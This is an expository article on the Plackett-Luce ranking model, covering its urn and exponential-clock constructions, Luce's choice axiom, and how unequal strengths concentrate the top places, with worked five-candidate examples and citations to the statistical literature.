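# The Plackett-Luce Ranking Model: How Unequal Strengths Decide Who Fills the Top Positions

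## The Plackett-Luce model: strengths, sequential draws and rankings

The Plackett-Luce model is a probability distribution over rankings. Each alternative, such as a candidate or a horse, has a positive number called its strength. The model fills the ranking at random from the top down. Each alternative's probability of taking first place is proportional to its strength. Second place is then drawn from the remaining alternatives by the same rule, and so on until all are ranked. Strong alternatives usually finish near the top, but any order can occur.

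The model is named after two people whose work led to the formula by separate routes. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a theory of choice in 1959, and the ranking formula follows from it with one further assumption. The statistician Plackett (1975) derived the formula in *The Analysis of Permutations* and applied his results to votes at elections. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Kim (2023) mention two other uses in *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library*. Gamblers use the money staked on each horse as its strength, and players at the last table of a poker tournament use their chip counts the same way when they want to divide the prize money early. Diaconis has disputed the poker use elsewhere.

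### The urn

Suppose an urn holds n balls, one for each alternative, and ball i has weight θi, the strength of alternative i. We draw the balls one at a time without putting any back. At each draw, the chance of drawing a particular ball is its weight divided by the total weight of the balls still in the urn. The order of the draws gives the ranking, with the first ball drawn in first place.

For a ranking a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, from first place to last, the chances multiply:

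P(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) = θ(a₁)/[θ(a₁) + … + θ(aₙ)] × θ(a₂)/[θ(a₂) + … + θ(aₙ)] × … × θ(aₙ₋₁)/[θ(aₙ₋₁) + θ(aₙ)]

Each denominator equals the previous one minus the strength of the item just drawn. The model assumes that the same strengths apply at every position, an assumption that researchers have tested on races and ballots.

Take an election with five candidates, A to E, whose strengths are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The total is 16. The ranking A, B, C, D, E comes about like this:

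| Position | Still in the urn | Total strength | Drawn | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 16 | A | 8/16 |
| 2 | B, C, D, E | 8 | B | 4/8 |
| 3 | C, D, E | 4 | C | 2/4 |
| 4 | D, E | 2 | D | 1/2 |
| 5 | E | 1 | E | 1 |

The product is 1/16, or 6.25%. If all five strengths were equal, a case voting theorists call impartial culture, each of the 120 possible rankings would have probability 1/120, about 0.8%. The reverse ranking E, D, C, B, A has probability 1/16 × 1/15 × 2/14 × 4/12 = 1/5040, about 0.02%. No ranking has a probability above 1/16 or below 1/5040. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that swapping two neighbours in a ranking so that the weaker stands above the stronger lowers the ranking's probability. The ranking in order of strength is therefore always the most likely. Here it ties with A, B, C, E, D because D and E are equally strong. Even so, only one ballot in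 eight shows either ranking.

Drawing without removing anything from the urn can give the same ranking probabilities. In *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, Marden (2017) describes a vase with an endless supply of coloured balls, half of them in A's colour, a quarter in B's, and so on. Each new colour takes the next free place in the ranking, and repeated colours are ignored. Once A has appeared, the chance that B is the next new colour is 1/4 for the next draw, plus 1/2 × 1/4 for B coming after one more A, plus 1/4 × 1/4 for B coming after two, and so on. The series adds up to 1/2, which matches the 4/8 in the table.

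The vase also applies to a library imagined by the mathematician Tsetlin, where readers ask for book i with probability proportional to its popularity and always return it to the left end of a single shelf. After a long time, the books stand in order of their last use, with the most recent on the left. The requests, taken from latest to earliest, are draws from the vase, so the order of the shelf follows the Plackett-Luce model with popularities as strengths.

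### Ratios, utilities and noise

Multiplying all the strengths by ten leaves the probability of every ranking unchanged, because the numerator and denominator of each factor in the formula are both multiplied by ten. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so Borga, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2025), in *Permuton and Local Limits for the Luce Model*, rescale their strengths freely. The most common choice is to make the strengths add up to 1. Each alternative's strength is then a share, written p, which equals its chance of coming first. In the example the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16.

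The model therefore has n − 1 free parameters for n alternatives. With five candidates, four parameters determine the probabilities of all 120 rankings, while an unrestricted distribution would need 119. This small number of parameters explains both the model's popularity and most of its difficulties with data. Plackett's own framework was more general and allowed up to n! − 1 parameters.

Many authors write strength as θ = exp(βu), where u is the alternative's utility and β is a positive noise parameter. Utilities, unlike strengths, can be zero or negative. Adding the same amount to every utility multiplies all the strengths by the same constant, so only differences in utility matter. The strengths 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 correspond to utilities 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 with β = 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Doubling β squares each strength, giving 64, 16, 4, 1 and 1, and raises A's share from 50%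 to 74%. Halving β from 0.693 lowers A's share to 34%. As β approaches zero, all five shares approach one fifth.

A larger β means less noise, which is equivalent to more unequal strengths because the formula contains only the product βu. We therefore can't tell from rankings alone whether voters perceive small differences with little noise or large differences with a lot of noise.

### Ballots that stop early

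Many voters do not rank everyone. The probability of a truncated ballot is the product of the factors for the places the voter filled. A ballot that lists B and then A has probability 4/16 × 8/12 = 1/6. The later factors can be left out because, whatever the strengths of C, D and E, the probabilities of their six possible orders after B and A add up to 1.

This assumes, as Marden explains, that the pattern of missing places is independent of the full ranking the voter has in mind and does not depend on the strengths. The condition holds automatically when a poll asks everyone for the same number of names, but it may well fail when voters decide for themselves how many to give. In the 1980 presidential election of the American Psychological Association, 5,738 people ranked all five candidates, 5,141 gave only a first choice, 2,462 gave two choices and 2,108 gave three. Marden notes that one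 can show statistically that the independence condition fails for these ballots.

A different kind of partial ranking comes from someone who saw only some of the alternatives. If a judge receives just A, C and E and ranks them in that order, the denominators contain only those three strengths, so the probability is 8/11 × 2/3 = 16/33, about 48%. If a voter can choose among all five, the probability of listing A and then C is only 8/16 × 2/8 = 1/8. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling rankings in R*, warn that the two kinds of ranking need different formulas, and that a given program tends to accept only one kind.

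### Subsets and pairs

If a voter ranks all five candidates and we then remove B and D, the chance that A, C and E appear in that order is also 16/33. For any subset of the alternatives, their relative order in the full ranking follows a Plackett-Luce model with their original strengths. Chatterjee and colleagues treat this consistency as the property that characterises the model.

For a subset of two, the model gives the Bradley-Terry rule, the standard formula for paired contests, under which i ranks above j with probability θi/(θi + θj). A ranks above B on two ballots in three and above E on eight in nine, while D and E split evenly. Odds multiply along a chain. The odds of A over B and of B over C are both 2 to 1, so the odds of A over C must be 4 to 1. Paired comparisons alone are enough to test this strong restriction.

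The Bradley-Terry pair rule can lead to ranking models other than Plackett-Luce. In a model Mallows introduced in 1957, a judge settles each pair separately at random by this rule, keeps the results if they form a consistent ranking, and otherwise starts again. For A, B and C with strengths 8, 4 and 2, the ranking A, B, C then has probability 32/74, about 43%, against 8/21, about 38%, in the Plackett-Luce model. A finishes above B 70% of the time, up from 67% for the pair alone, because discarding inconsistent results favours the stronger side. In the Plackett-Luce model, each pair has the same odds within a full ranking as it has alone.

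### From Luce's axiom to the formula

Luce's theory concerns single choices. Let T be a set of alternatives on offer and S a smaller set inside it. Luce's axiom is the requirement that, for every r in S,

P(r chosen from T) = P(the choice from T falls in S) × P(r chosen from S).

Marden illustrates Luce's choice axiom with a choice among Coke, Pepsi, 7-up and Sprite. The probability that Coke is the favourite must equal the probability that either cola is the favourite, times the probability that Coke is chosen over Pepsi when only those two are available. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, show that the axiom holds exactly when the odds of choosing a over b are the same whatever else is available.

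Suppose every alternative has some chance of winning against every other. Let T be the full set and define the strength θi of alternative i as its probability of being chosen from T. Rearranging the axiom then gives the probability of choosing i from S as θi divided by the sum of the strengths in S. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, notes that the choice probabilities determine the strengths up to multiplication by a constant. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that when some alternatives have no chance against others, a chooser who satisfies the axiom behaves as if first keeping only the alternatives that are best under some fixed preference, then choosing among those in proportion to strength.

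To get from choices to a ranking, one must also assume that a person ranks by choosing the best of all the items, then the best of what remains, and so on, with each choice following the same probabilities as a fresh choice from that smaller set. Luce called this the Ranking Postulate. Plackett's reasoning, which Marden retells as a horse race, makes the same assumption that a horse's chance of coming second, given the winner, is its chance of winning a race without that winner. This is plausible if the runners ignore one another, but less so if jockeys ease off once first place is taken. The postulate and Luce's axiom can fail separately, so Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo (1974), in *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige*, tested each of them on people's judgments of occupations.

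The model also assumes a direction of ranking. A voter could instead reject the worst alternative first, then the worst of the rest, and Luce's axiom could apply equally well to those rejections. If each alternative has rejection strength 1/θ, the two procedures agree on every pair, but they can disagree about whole rankings. For A, B and C, with strengths 8, 4 and 2, the order A, C, B has probability 8/14 × 2/6 = 19% if the voter picks the best first and 2/7 × 4/5 = 23% if the voter rejects the worst first. Marden gives a short proof that the two directions match on all rankings only when all alternatives are equally strong. If A's strength is 1, equating the two probabilities of A, B, C makes C's strength the square of B's, and equating those of A, C, B makes B's the square of C's. Both conditions hold only if B and C also have strength 1. Luce's axiom therefore cannot hold for both choosing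 the best and rejecting the worst unless the voter ranks entirely at random or the ranking probabilities depend on the direction.

The model can also be derived by starting with rankings instead of choices. In *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen (2020) split the alternatives into two groups, S and T. They assume that the order within T is independent of the event that all of S came first in some particular order. In the election, voters who placed A and B at the top would then be as likely as other voters to put C above D. This assumption alone implies the Plackett-Luce formula. If people also choose from a smaller set by picking the member they rank highest, Luce's axiom follows. The derivation therefore depends on one claim about human behaviour, that what people have already ranked has no bearing on how they order the rest.

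### Exponential clocks and Gumbel noise

A different construction gives the same distribution over rankings. Each alternative has an independent clock that rings once, after a random time. The probability that clock i has not rung by time t is exp(−θi t), so it rings after 1/θi on average. The ranking is the order in which the clocks ring. In the example, A's clock rings after 1/8 of a time unit on average, B's after 1/4, C's after 1/2, and D's and E's after 1.

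Clock i rings first at time t if it rings then, which has density θi exp(−θi t), and every other clock is still silent, which has probability exp(−t × sum of the other strengths). The product is θi exp(−t × sum of all strengths), and integrating it over all t gives θi divided by the sum of all strengths, which is the probability that i is drawn first from the urn. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so a clock that has not yet rung has the same distribution of remaining time as a new one. The same calculation therefore gives the second draw, with the winner's strength removed from the sum. Chatterjee and colleagues instead prove the result by integrating over all the ringing times at once.

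The clocks make subset consistency obvious. Unplug B's clock and D's, and the others ring exactly when they would have rung anyway.

Taking logarithms turns the race into a ranking by noisy scores. A clock's ringing time is a standard exponential variable Y divided by θi, so minus its logarithm is log θi − log Y. The alternative that rings first has the largest value of this sum of log θi and a random term, −log Y. The random term has the Gumbel distribution (Yellott and others of his period call it the double exponential), under which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Adding independent Gumbel noise to each value of βu and sorting from high to low therefore gives the ranking. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, nearly twice the gap of 0.69 in log strength between A and B, or between B and C, in the example. On the scale of u the standard deviation is about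 1.28/β, which is why β is called the noise parameter.

Psychologists had thought in this way since 1927, when L. L. Thurstone proposed that each object produces a fluctuating impression and that people pick the object whose impression is strongest at that moment. Thurstone used normal noise. Holman and Marley later showed that Gumbel noise yields Luce's axiom exactly. Yellott showed that other distributions also work for comparisons of two objects, but that Gumbel is the only one that works once the experiment includes choices among three, provided that the noise terms are independent and identically distributed.

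Yellott also derived Gumbel noise from a premise that is easier to accept than Luce's axiom. A person chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the choice is instead from k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk, it seems reasonable that the chance of taking coffee should not change. Within Thurstone's framework, this requirement alone implies Gumbel noise and therefore Luce's axiom. The premise is easier to accept because it multiplies every option equally, while the best-known objections to the axiom come from experiments that multiply or imitate only one option.

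The choice of Gumbel noise may matter little, at least for pairs. A table in Luce's 1959 monograph shows that normal noise and Luce's choice axiom give almost identical predictions for paired comparisons. Marden conjectures that all reasonable noise distributions give nearly the same choice probabilities, though he deliberately leaves "reasonable" and "nearly" vague. He recommends the Gumbel version mostly because it is the easiest to compute.

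Marden also notes that sorting once on a single set of noisy impressions generally gives a different distribution of rankings from picking the best, forming new impressions of what is left, picking again, and so on. With Gumbel noise, the two procedures give the same distribution. He is inclined to call this "a bit of a fluke", while allowing that he may be wrong. It seems less of a fluke than he thinks when the model is described with clocks, because a race without memory has the same distribution of outcomes whether the old clocks run on or new ones replace them. Nobody can tell from rankings that fit the model whether the people behind them judged once or several times.

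The derivation from the axiom assumes nothing about the mental process behind a choice, but it requires that the odds between two alternatives stay fixed whatever else is available and that ranking is repeated choice. The derivation from the clocks produces the whole ranking from one mechanism, but it requires noise that follows a specific distribution, has the same spread for every alternative, and is independent between them.

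### Unequal alternatives and unlike voters

In work on rankings, "heterogeneity" can mean inequality among the alternatives, as when A has strength 8 and E has strength 1, or difference among the people who rank them, as when the strengths vary from one group of voters to another. Turner and colleagues use the word in the second sense, for groups of judges to whom the items have different worth. The two can occur together or separately. For example, if the strengths are very unequal but the same for every voter, all ballots are draws from the same urn and differ only by chance.

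Rankings can vary because people misjudge a correct order or, where no correct order exists, because their tastes differ. Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2013) study both cases in *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, using pictures that people ranked by number of dots and ten kinds of sushi ranked by 5,000 restaurant customers in Japan. The Plackett-Luce model treats both kinds of variation alike, and its noise has the same spread for every item. Sea urchin, which some diners love and others hate, needs a wider spread than tuna roll, which few people dislike. Mao and colleagues fitted the sushi rankings better with a model that gave each item its own spread.

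An example shows how much the two kinds of heterogeneity differ. Suppose half the voters have strengths 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 for candidates A to E, and the other half have the reverse, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each half is a voting bloc, a group that shares one set of strengths, and the electorate is a mixture of the two. Across all voters, A to E receive first places in the ratio 9 : 5 : 4 : 5 : 9. Someone who saw only first choices would take these numbers as the strengths and conclude that the candidates were fairly evenly matched, though each voter's largest strength is eight times the smallest.

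The mixture differs from a single urn in its second choices. Among ballots that put A first, a single urn with strengths 9, 5, 4, 5 and 9 would place E second 39% of the time and B second 22% of the time, but the mixture places them second 17% and 45% of the time. A voter who puts A first probably belongs to the bloc that likes A, and that bloc likes B and not E. Knowing the first choice changes the odds on the second, so Luce's axiom fails for the ballots as a whole although every voter obeys it. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models is generally not a Plackett-Luce model, so a poor fit to an electorate's ballots may mean only that the electorate contains groups with different preferences.

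## How unequal strengths fill the top positions

Suppose that all voters belong to a single bloc whose strengths we know, so that every ballot is drawn from the same urn. The strengths then determine each alternative's chance of taking each place. A comes first on half the ballots, but how often A and its nearest rivals take the other high places depends on which alternatives remain in the urn after each draw.

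### The chance of each place

Alternative i comes first with probability pᵢ, its share. For i to come second, some other alternative j must come first, which has probability pⱼ. The shares of everything still in the urn then add up to 1 − pⱼ, so i comes next with probability pᵢ/(1 − pⱼ). Adding up over every possible winner gives

P(i comes second) = pᵢ × Σ pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ), where the sum runs over all j other than i.

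For A, the terms of the sum are 1/3 for B, 1/7 for C and 1/15 each for D and E. They add up to 0.610, and half of that, 0.305, is A's probability of finishing second. The same reasoning works for later places, but the sums grow quickly. Third place requires a sum over all ordered pairs that could come before i, and fifth place among 100 alternatives requires a sum over about 90 million ordered lists.

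The exponential clocks give a shorter method, which Borga and colleagues use to study long rankings. If clock i rings at time t, each other clock j has already rung with probability 1 − exp(−θj t), independently of the rest. Item i's place is one more than the number of clocks that have already rung, and the distribution of that number is easy to compute. Averaging over the time t at which clock i rings then gives the probabilities of all of i's possible places at once.

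For the five candidates, the chances are as follows.

| Candidate | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.305 | 0.142 | 0.045 | 0.008 | 0.805 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.319 | 0.253 | 0.136 | 0.042 | 0.569 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.183 | 0.278 | 0.261 | 0.153 | 0.308 |
| D | 0.063 | 0.096 | 0.163 | 0.279 | 0.399 | 0.159 |
| E | 0.063 | 0.096 | 0.163 | 0.279 | 0.399 | 0.159 |

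A and B fill the top two places on 41.7% of ballots. The order A, B has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, and the order B, A has probability 1/4 × 2/3 = 0.167. D and E fill the top two places on fewer than 1% of ballots. If all five strengths were equal, each of the ten pairs would do so on 10%.

Less noise concentrates the top positions among the strongest candidates. Doubling β raises A's chance of first place from 0.50 to 0.74 and lowers B's from 0.25 to 0.19. But B's chance of finishing in the top two rises from 0.57 to 0.74, because B now comes second on more than half of all ballots. A and B fill the top two places on 71% of ballots.

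### Inequality is the cause, and removal softens it

Drawing without replacement favours the strong, since a strong alternative that misses first place gets another chance against a weaker field. In the Plackett-Luce model, A is in the top two with probability 0.805. If we put each ball back after drawing it, A would turn up at least once in two draws with probability 1 − (1/2)² = 0.75. When A misses first place, the winner's ball is no longer in the urn, so A's chance at the next draw is 2/3 if B won, 4/7 if C won and 8/15 if D or E won. With replacement it would be 1/2 each time.

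However, removal also takes A out of the urn once A has won, and this effect is larger. With replacement, A would take half of all first places and half of all second places. Without replacement, it takes only 30% of second places, so its share of the top two places is 40% instead of 50%. Its share falls to 32% for the top three places and 25% for the top four. For the whole ballot it must be 20%, since A appears exactly once on each.

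This pattern holds for any strengths. One list of numbers is more even than another with the same total if its largest entry is no larger, the sum of its two largest entries is no larger, and so on down the list. Mathematicians say that the less even list majorizes the other. Kochar and Korwar (2001), in *On random sampling without replacement from a finite population*, proved that the chances of a top-k place, divided by k, are more even than the shares. Yu (2012), in *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement*, proved that this list becomes more even each time k increases, until every entry is 1/n at k = n.

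Yu's proof compares a strong and a weak alternative in neighbouring places, with all earlier draws fixed. The order strong-then-weak is at least as likely as weak-then-strong, because drawing the stronger one first leaves a smaller total strength to divide by in the next draw. Summing over all such pairs shows that the chance of a place going to one of the m strongest alternatives never rises from one place to the next. In the table, A and B together take 75% of first places, 62% of second places and 40% of third places. An individual alternative other than the strongest can still be more likely to take a later place than an earlier one, as B is for second place compared with first.

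The concentration therefore comes from the unequal strengths. With equal strengths, the same urn and removal rule give every alternative the same chance at every place. Kochar and Korwar also show that the expected combined share of the top two alternatives increases whenever the shares become less even. In the example, this expected share is 0.60, compared with 0.40 for equal strengths and 0.87 after β doubles.

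The chances also depend on how a procedure prevents repeats. Suppose a voter draws two names from the full urn and, if they are the same, throws both away and starts again. A then appears in the top two with probability 0.753, and the pair A and B fills it with probability 0.376. Both figures are lower than in the Plackett-Luce model, where the voter keeps the first name and redraws only the second. Starting again lowers A's chances because A causes most of the repeats. The statistician Hájek, who studied both procedures as sampling methods, conjectured in 1981 that the ratio between the highest and lowest chances of selection is always smaller when every repeat restarts the draw. Yu proved this, and also that the whole list of chances is more even.

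The difference between the table's columns also matters for elections, because a voting rule that counts only first places produces more lopsided results than one that counts the top two.

### The sum of squared shares

The sum of the squared shares measures how concentrated a set of strengths is. It is the chance that two voters picked at random agree on first place, since both put A first with probability equal to A's share squared, both put B first with probability equal to B's share squared, and so on. In the example it is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/256 + 1/256 ≈ 0.336.

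Simpson (1949) proposed this quantity in *Measurement of Diversity* as a measure of concentration for any population divided into groups. With n groups, it ranges from 1/n, when all are the same size, to 1, when one group contains everyone. Simpson also showed that the proportion of matching pairs in a sample gives an unbiased estimate. Suppose ten ballots give A five first places, B three, and C and D one each. Of the 45 pairs of ballots, 10 agree on A and 3 on B, so the estimate is 13/45 = 0.29. Summing the squares of the observed shares would give 0.36. That method overestimates on average because it counts each ballot as agreeing with itself.

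The effective number of alternatives is one divided by the sum of squared shares, here 2.98. Political scientists use the same formula to measure how fragmented a party system is. Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties* credits it to Laakso and Taagepera. According to that page, a value of 4.14 means that a party system is as fragmented as if it had 4.14 parties of equal size, but the value should not be read as a count of actual parties, since 3.00 can come from three parties or from as many as 23.

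The effective number limits the leader's share of first places but doesn't determine it. Three equally strong candidates have an effective number of 3, nearly the same as our five, but the leader's share is 33% among the three and 50% among the five. The leader's share is at least the sum of the squared shares, because that sum is an average of the shares weighted by the shares themselves. It is at most the square root of that sum, because the leader's own square is one of the terms. With a sum of 0.336, the leader must have between 34% and 58% of first places. As the number of alternatives grows, the leader therefore keeps a fixed share of first places only if the effective number stays bounded.

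The effective number describes the distribution of a population's first places but not its causes. In the electorate with two opposed blocs described earlier, it is 4.5 across all voters and 3.0 within each bloc. An analyst who looked only at the overall figure would miss most of the concentration in each voter's preferences.

### How many alternatives ever come first

Another way to see the effect of unequal strengths is to ask how many different alternatives receive any first places at all. One voter fails to put i first with probability 1 − pᵢ, so V independent voters all fail to do so with probability (1 − pᵢ)^V. The expected number of alternatives that at least one voter puts first is therefore

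Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^V], where the sum runs over all alternatives.

With ten voters, an average of 3.6 of the five candidates in the example are ranked first by at least one voter, compared with 4.5 if the strengths were equal. With fifty voters, the average rises to 4.9. Every alternative has a positive strength, so each eventually comes first as voters are added, but that can take very many voters for a weak one.

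The formula is a standard one for balls thrown at boxes. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) covers the case where the supply of boxes never runs out. The number of boxes hit then grows without limit, but more slowly than the number of balls. This is because the J most popular boxes add at most J to the count, and the others add on average at most V times their combined share, a share we can make as small as we like by choosing a large J. In elections with very many possible candidates, new names therefore keep appearing in first place, but the number of different names per voter falls towards zero.

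### When a leader survives a longer list

The leader's share is its strength divided by the total strength of all the alternatives. As n grows, this share stays above some fixed positive level exactly when the total strength of the leader's rivals, divided by the leader's strength, stays bounded.

This condition fails if the strongest alternative is never more than R times as strong as the weakest, because the leader's share is then at most R/(R + n − 1). With R = 8, as in the example, this upper bound is 67% for five alternatives, 7.5% for 100 and 0.8% for 1,000. The chance of a place in the top k is at most k times the leader's share, so for any fixed k it also goes to zero as n grows. An electorate can therefore spread its first places thinly because there are more alternatives of similar quality, even if it judges them as sharply as before.

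Suppose strength falls off as a power of rank, so that the i-th strongest alternative has strength i^(−s). The second then has 2^(−s) times the strength of the first, and the third has 3^(−s) times. The table gives the leader's share of first places, the combined share of the ten strongest, and the effective number.

| Exponent s | n | Leader | Top ten together | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
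| 0.5 | 100 | 5.4% | 27% | 67 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4,030 |
| 1 | 100 | 19% | 56% | 16 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10% | 30% | 58 |
| 2 | 100 | 61% | 95% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 61% | 94% | 2.5 |

For s below 1, the total strength grows roughly like n^(1−s)/(1 − s), and the leader's share shrinks like a power of n. At s = 1, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58. The leader's share still approaches zero as n grows, but n must be roughly squared to halve it, so the share remains large in any election or race of realistic size. For s above 1, the total converges, and the leader's share settles at a positive value, which is 60.8% for s = 2. Adding more alternatives at the bottom then has almost no effect on the top positions.

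The number of alternatives that come first at least once follows the same division. With 100 alternatives at s = 1, a hundred voters would put about 41 different alternatives first, compared with 63 if the strengths were equal. With s = 2 and an endless list, a hundred voters would put about 13 different alternatives first, and 10,000 voters about 138. The number grows roughly as the square root of the number of voters, because an alternative usually needs a share of at least about 1/V for any of V voters to put it first, and only about √V alternatives have a share that large.

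As the number of equally good rivals grows, a leader needs a larger utility advantage to keep the same share of first places. Suppose the leader's utility is one unit above that of n − 1 equally good rivals. Its share is exp(β)/(exp(β) + n − 1), so it wins half of the first places when β = ln(n − 1), which is 4.6 against 100 rivals and 9.2 against 10,000. We can therefore infer little from a β estimated with five alternatives about how dominant the leader would be among 500, unless we also know how good the other 495 are. All these results take the strengths as given. If the strengths are random, the leader's share varies from one draw to the next.

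### The top places as independent draws

When no alternative has a large share of the total strength, removing one hardly changes the others' chances, so the first few places should look like independent draws from the full set. Chatterjee and colleagues worked out how accurate this approximation is.

If k names are drawn independently, the probability of a list is the product of the names' shares. The Plackett-Luce probability is that product divided by 1 − p(a₁), then by 1 − p(a₁) − p(a₂), and so on, so it is larger for every list without repeats. Lists with repeats are impossible under the model. Both distributions add up to 1, so the total excess on the lists without repeats equals the chance that independent draws produce a repeat. That chance is also the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any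 event.

The problem is now the birthday problem with unequally likely birthdays. Among k draws there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability equal to the sum of squared shares, so the expected number of matching pairs, λ, is the product of the two. If the shares are small, the number of matches is approximately Poisson, and the chance of no match is about exp(−λ). The error from approximating by independent draws is therefore about 1 − exp(−λ).

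With an effective number N, λ is k(k − 1)/(2N), so the approximation holds when k is small compared with the square root of N. The actual number of alternatives matters only through N. For the power law with s = 1 and 100 alternatives, N is 16. For the top three, λ is then 0.182 and the formula gives an error of 0.167, while the exact chance of a repeat is 0.165. The Poisson step is rough in the five-candidate example, where one candidate has half of the total strength. For the top two, the exact error is 0.336 and the formula gives 0.285.

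Strengths that fall off in equal steps, n, n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 1, give a more favourable case. Chatterjee and colleagues call these the Sukhatme weights, after a classical result on the gaps between ordered exponential variables. The sum of squared shares is about 4/(3n), so 10,000 alternatives have an effective number of 7,500. The error is 0.6% for the top ten and about 48% for the top hundred. In general, the approximation works while k is much smaller than √n. (For k = c√n the paper prints λ as c²/3, but the sum of squares makes it 2c²/3.)

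A small total error can hide a large one for particular lists. Chatterjee and colleagues bound the worst case separately. If no share exceeds one half, the independent-draw probability of a list falls short of the true one by a proportion of at most

1 − exp(−2[(k − 1)p₁ + (k − 2)p₂ + … + pₖ₋₁]),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares in descending order. The list that suffers most is the one made up of the strongest alternatives. In the power law with s = 1 and n = 100, the three strongest fill the top three places in order of strength 1.74 times as often as independent draws would suggest, even though the total error is only 0.165.

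In one extreme construction, k favourites each have share k^(−7/4), and a very large number of others divide the rest equally. As k grows, with n growing much faster than k², the chance of a repeat goes to zero, so independent draws describe the top k places almost perfectly. Yet the probability that the k favourites fill those places exceeds the independent-draw estimate by a factor that grows without limit. This event is so rare that the error barely affects the overall accuracy, but it makes independent draws unsuitable for estimating how often the favourites take all the top places.

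### The bottom places

When the strengths are 1, 2, 3, …, n, first place in a long ranking is spread across many alternatives, but last place usually goes to one of the weakest few. The strongest alternative comes first with probability 2/(n + 1), which is 18% for ten alternatives and 0.2% for a thousand. Chatterjee and colleagues find, to their surprise, that the probability of the weakest coming last tends to 0.516 as n grows. Borga and colleagues find that it is already close to this limit in short lists, at 0.518 for ten alternatives and 0.516 for twenty. In long lists, the next four weakest come last with probabilities of about 0.213, 0.107, 0.060 and 0.035, so one of the five weakest comes last 93% of the time. In a list of a thousand, one of the five strongest comes first 1% of the time.

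The difference arises because the strongest clock competes with the combined rate of all the others at the start of the race, whereas by the end nearly all the fast clocks have rung and only a few slow ones remain. The weakest clock rings after 1 time unit on average, the next after 1/2 and the third after 1/3, so only clocks with rates comparable to the slowest are likely to be still running late in the race. The weakest clock's chance of ringing last is the integral over t of exp(−t), the density of its ringing time, times the product of 1 − exp(−jt) for j = 2, 3 and so on, which is the probability that all the others have rung by time t.

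Chatterjee and colleagues also determined which strengths produce this behaviour. List the strengths from weakest to strongest as an infinite sequence θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ …, and let f(t) be the sum of exp(−θᵢt), which is the expected number of clocks that have not rung by time t. Let t₀ be the time after which f is finite. As n grows, the bottom places converge to a fixed distribution over particular alternatives if and only if t₀ is finite and f(t₀) is infinite.

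Equal strengths fail the test, because infinitely many clocks have not yet rung at any given moment, and each alternative's chance of coming last is 1/n, which goes to zero. Any sequence of bounded strengths also fails. Strengths that grow very slowly can pass. If θᵢ is the logarithm of i + 1, then f is finite for every t above 1 and infinite at 1, and the bottom places have a limiting distribution. Among a million such alternatives, the strongest is only 20 times as strong as the weakest. Its probability of coming first is only 8% greater than one in a million, so the top of the ranking is nearly a fair lottery. Yet the chance that the weakest comes last tends to a positive limit as the list grows.

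The result can fail if the strengths grow slightly faster. If θᵢ is log(i + 1) + 2 log log(i + 1), then f is infinite before time 1 and finite at time 1. There is a positive chance that all the clocks have rung by time 1, even though the expected number still silent just before then is infinite. In that event, the last clock to ring belongs to an alternative arbitrarily far up the list, so no fixed group of alternatives keeps all the probability. With strengths 1, 2, 3 and so on, which grow much faster, the bottom places settle again. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the growth rate alone doesn't determine whether they settle.

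Particular alternatives can keep a fixed share of the first places only if the total strength of all the others stays bounded compared with theirs, which rules out even the power law with s = 1. Logarithmically rising strengths can be enough for particular alternatives to keep a fixed share of the last places.

### A dominant leader and a disordered field

A concentrated top also implies little about the order of the alternatives below it. One measure of order is L, the largest number of alternatives we can pick out of a ranking so that they are in order of strength. Sorting the whole ranking of n alternatives by strength then requires moving n − L of them, one at a time. When all n alternatives are equally strong, L is about 2√n, or 200 out of 10,000.

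Borga and Dubach (2026), in *The longest increasing subsequences of Luce permutations and permutons*, found how L, the length of the longest increasing subsequence, grows for any strengths. If the alternatives are grouped into bands within which strengths differ by at most a factor of e (about 2.7), then L is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the square roots of the band sizes. Alternatives in the same band have nearly equal strengths and finish in nearly random order, so a band of m alternatives contributes about √m.

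If each alternative is half as strong as the one before, every band has one or two members and L is proportional to n, so a fixed fraction of the ranking stands in order. If the strengths are i^(−s), the bands get larger down the list, the last few contain most of the alternatives, and L grows like √n for every value of s. Even at s = 2, where the strongest alternative takes 61% of first places and the ten strongest take about 95%, L grows at the same rate as when all the alternatives are equally strong.

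## Strengths drawn at random, and very long rankings

Nobody knows the strengths of real candidates or products in advance, so people who simulate rankings or estimate strengths from a few ballots often start by drawing the strengths at random. How concentrated the top positions are then depends on the distribution of the draws, especially on how often it produces very large strengths.

### Gamma strengths

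A convenient choice is to draw n strengths independently from a gamma distribution with shape a, whose density at x is proportional to x^(a−1) exp(−x). The ratio of a strength's standard deviation to its average is 1/√a, which is 0.32 at a = 10, 1 at a = 1 and 3.2 at a = 0.1. Dividing the strengths by their total gives shares that follow a Dirichlet distribution with concentration parameter a. At a = 1, every way of dividing the total among the alternatives is equally likely. Smaller values of a give a few dominant alternatives and many negligible ones.

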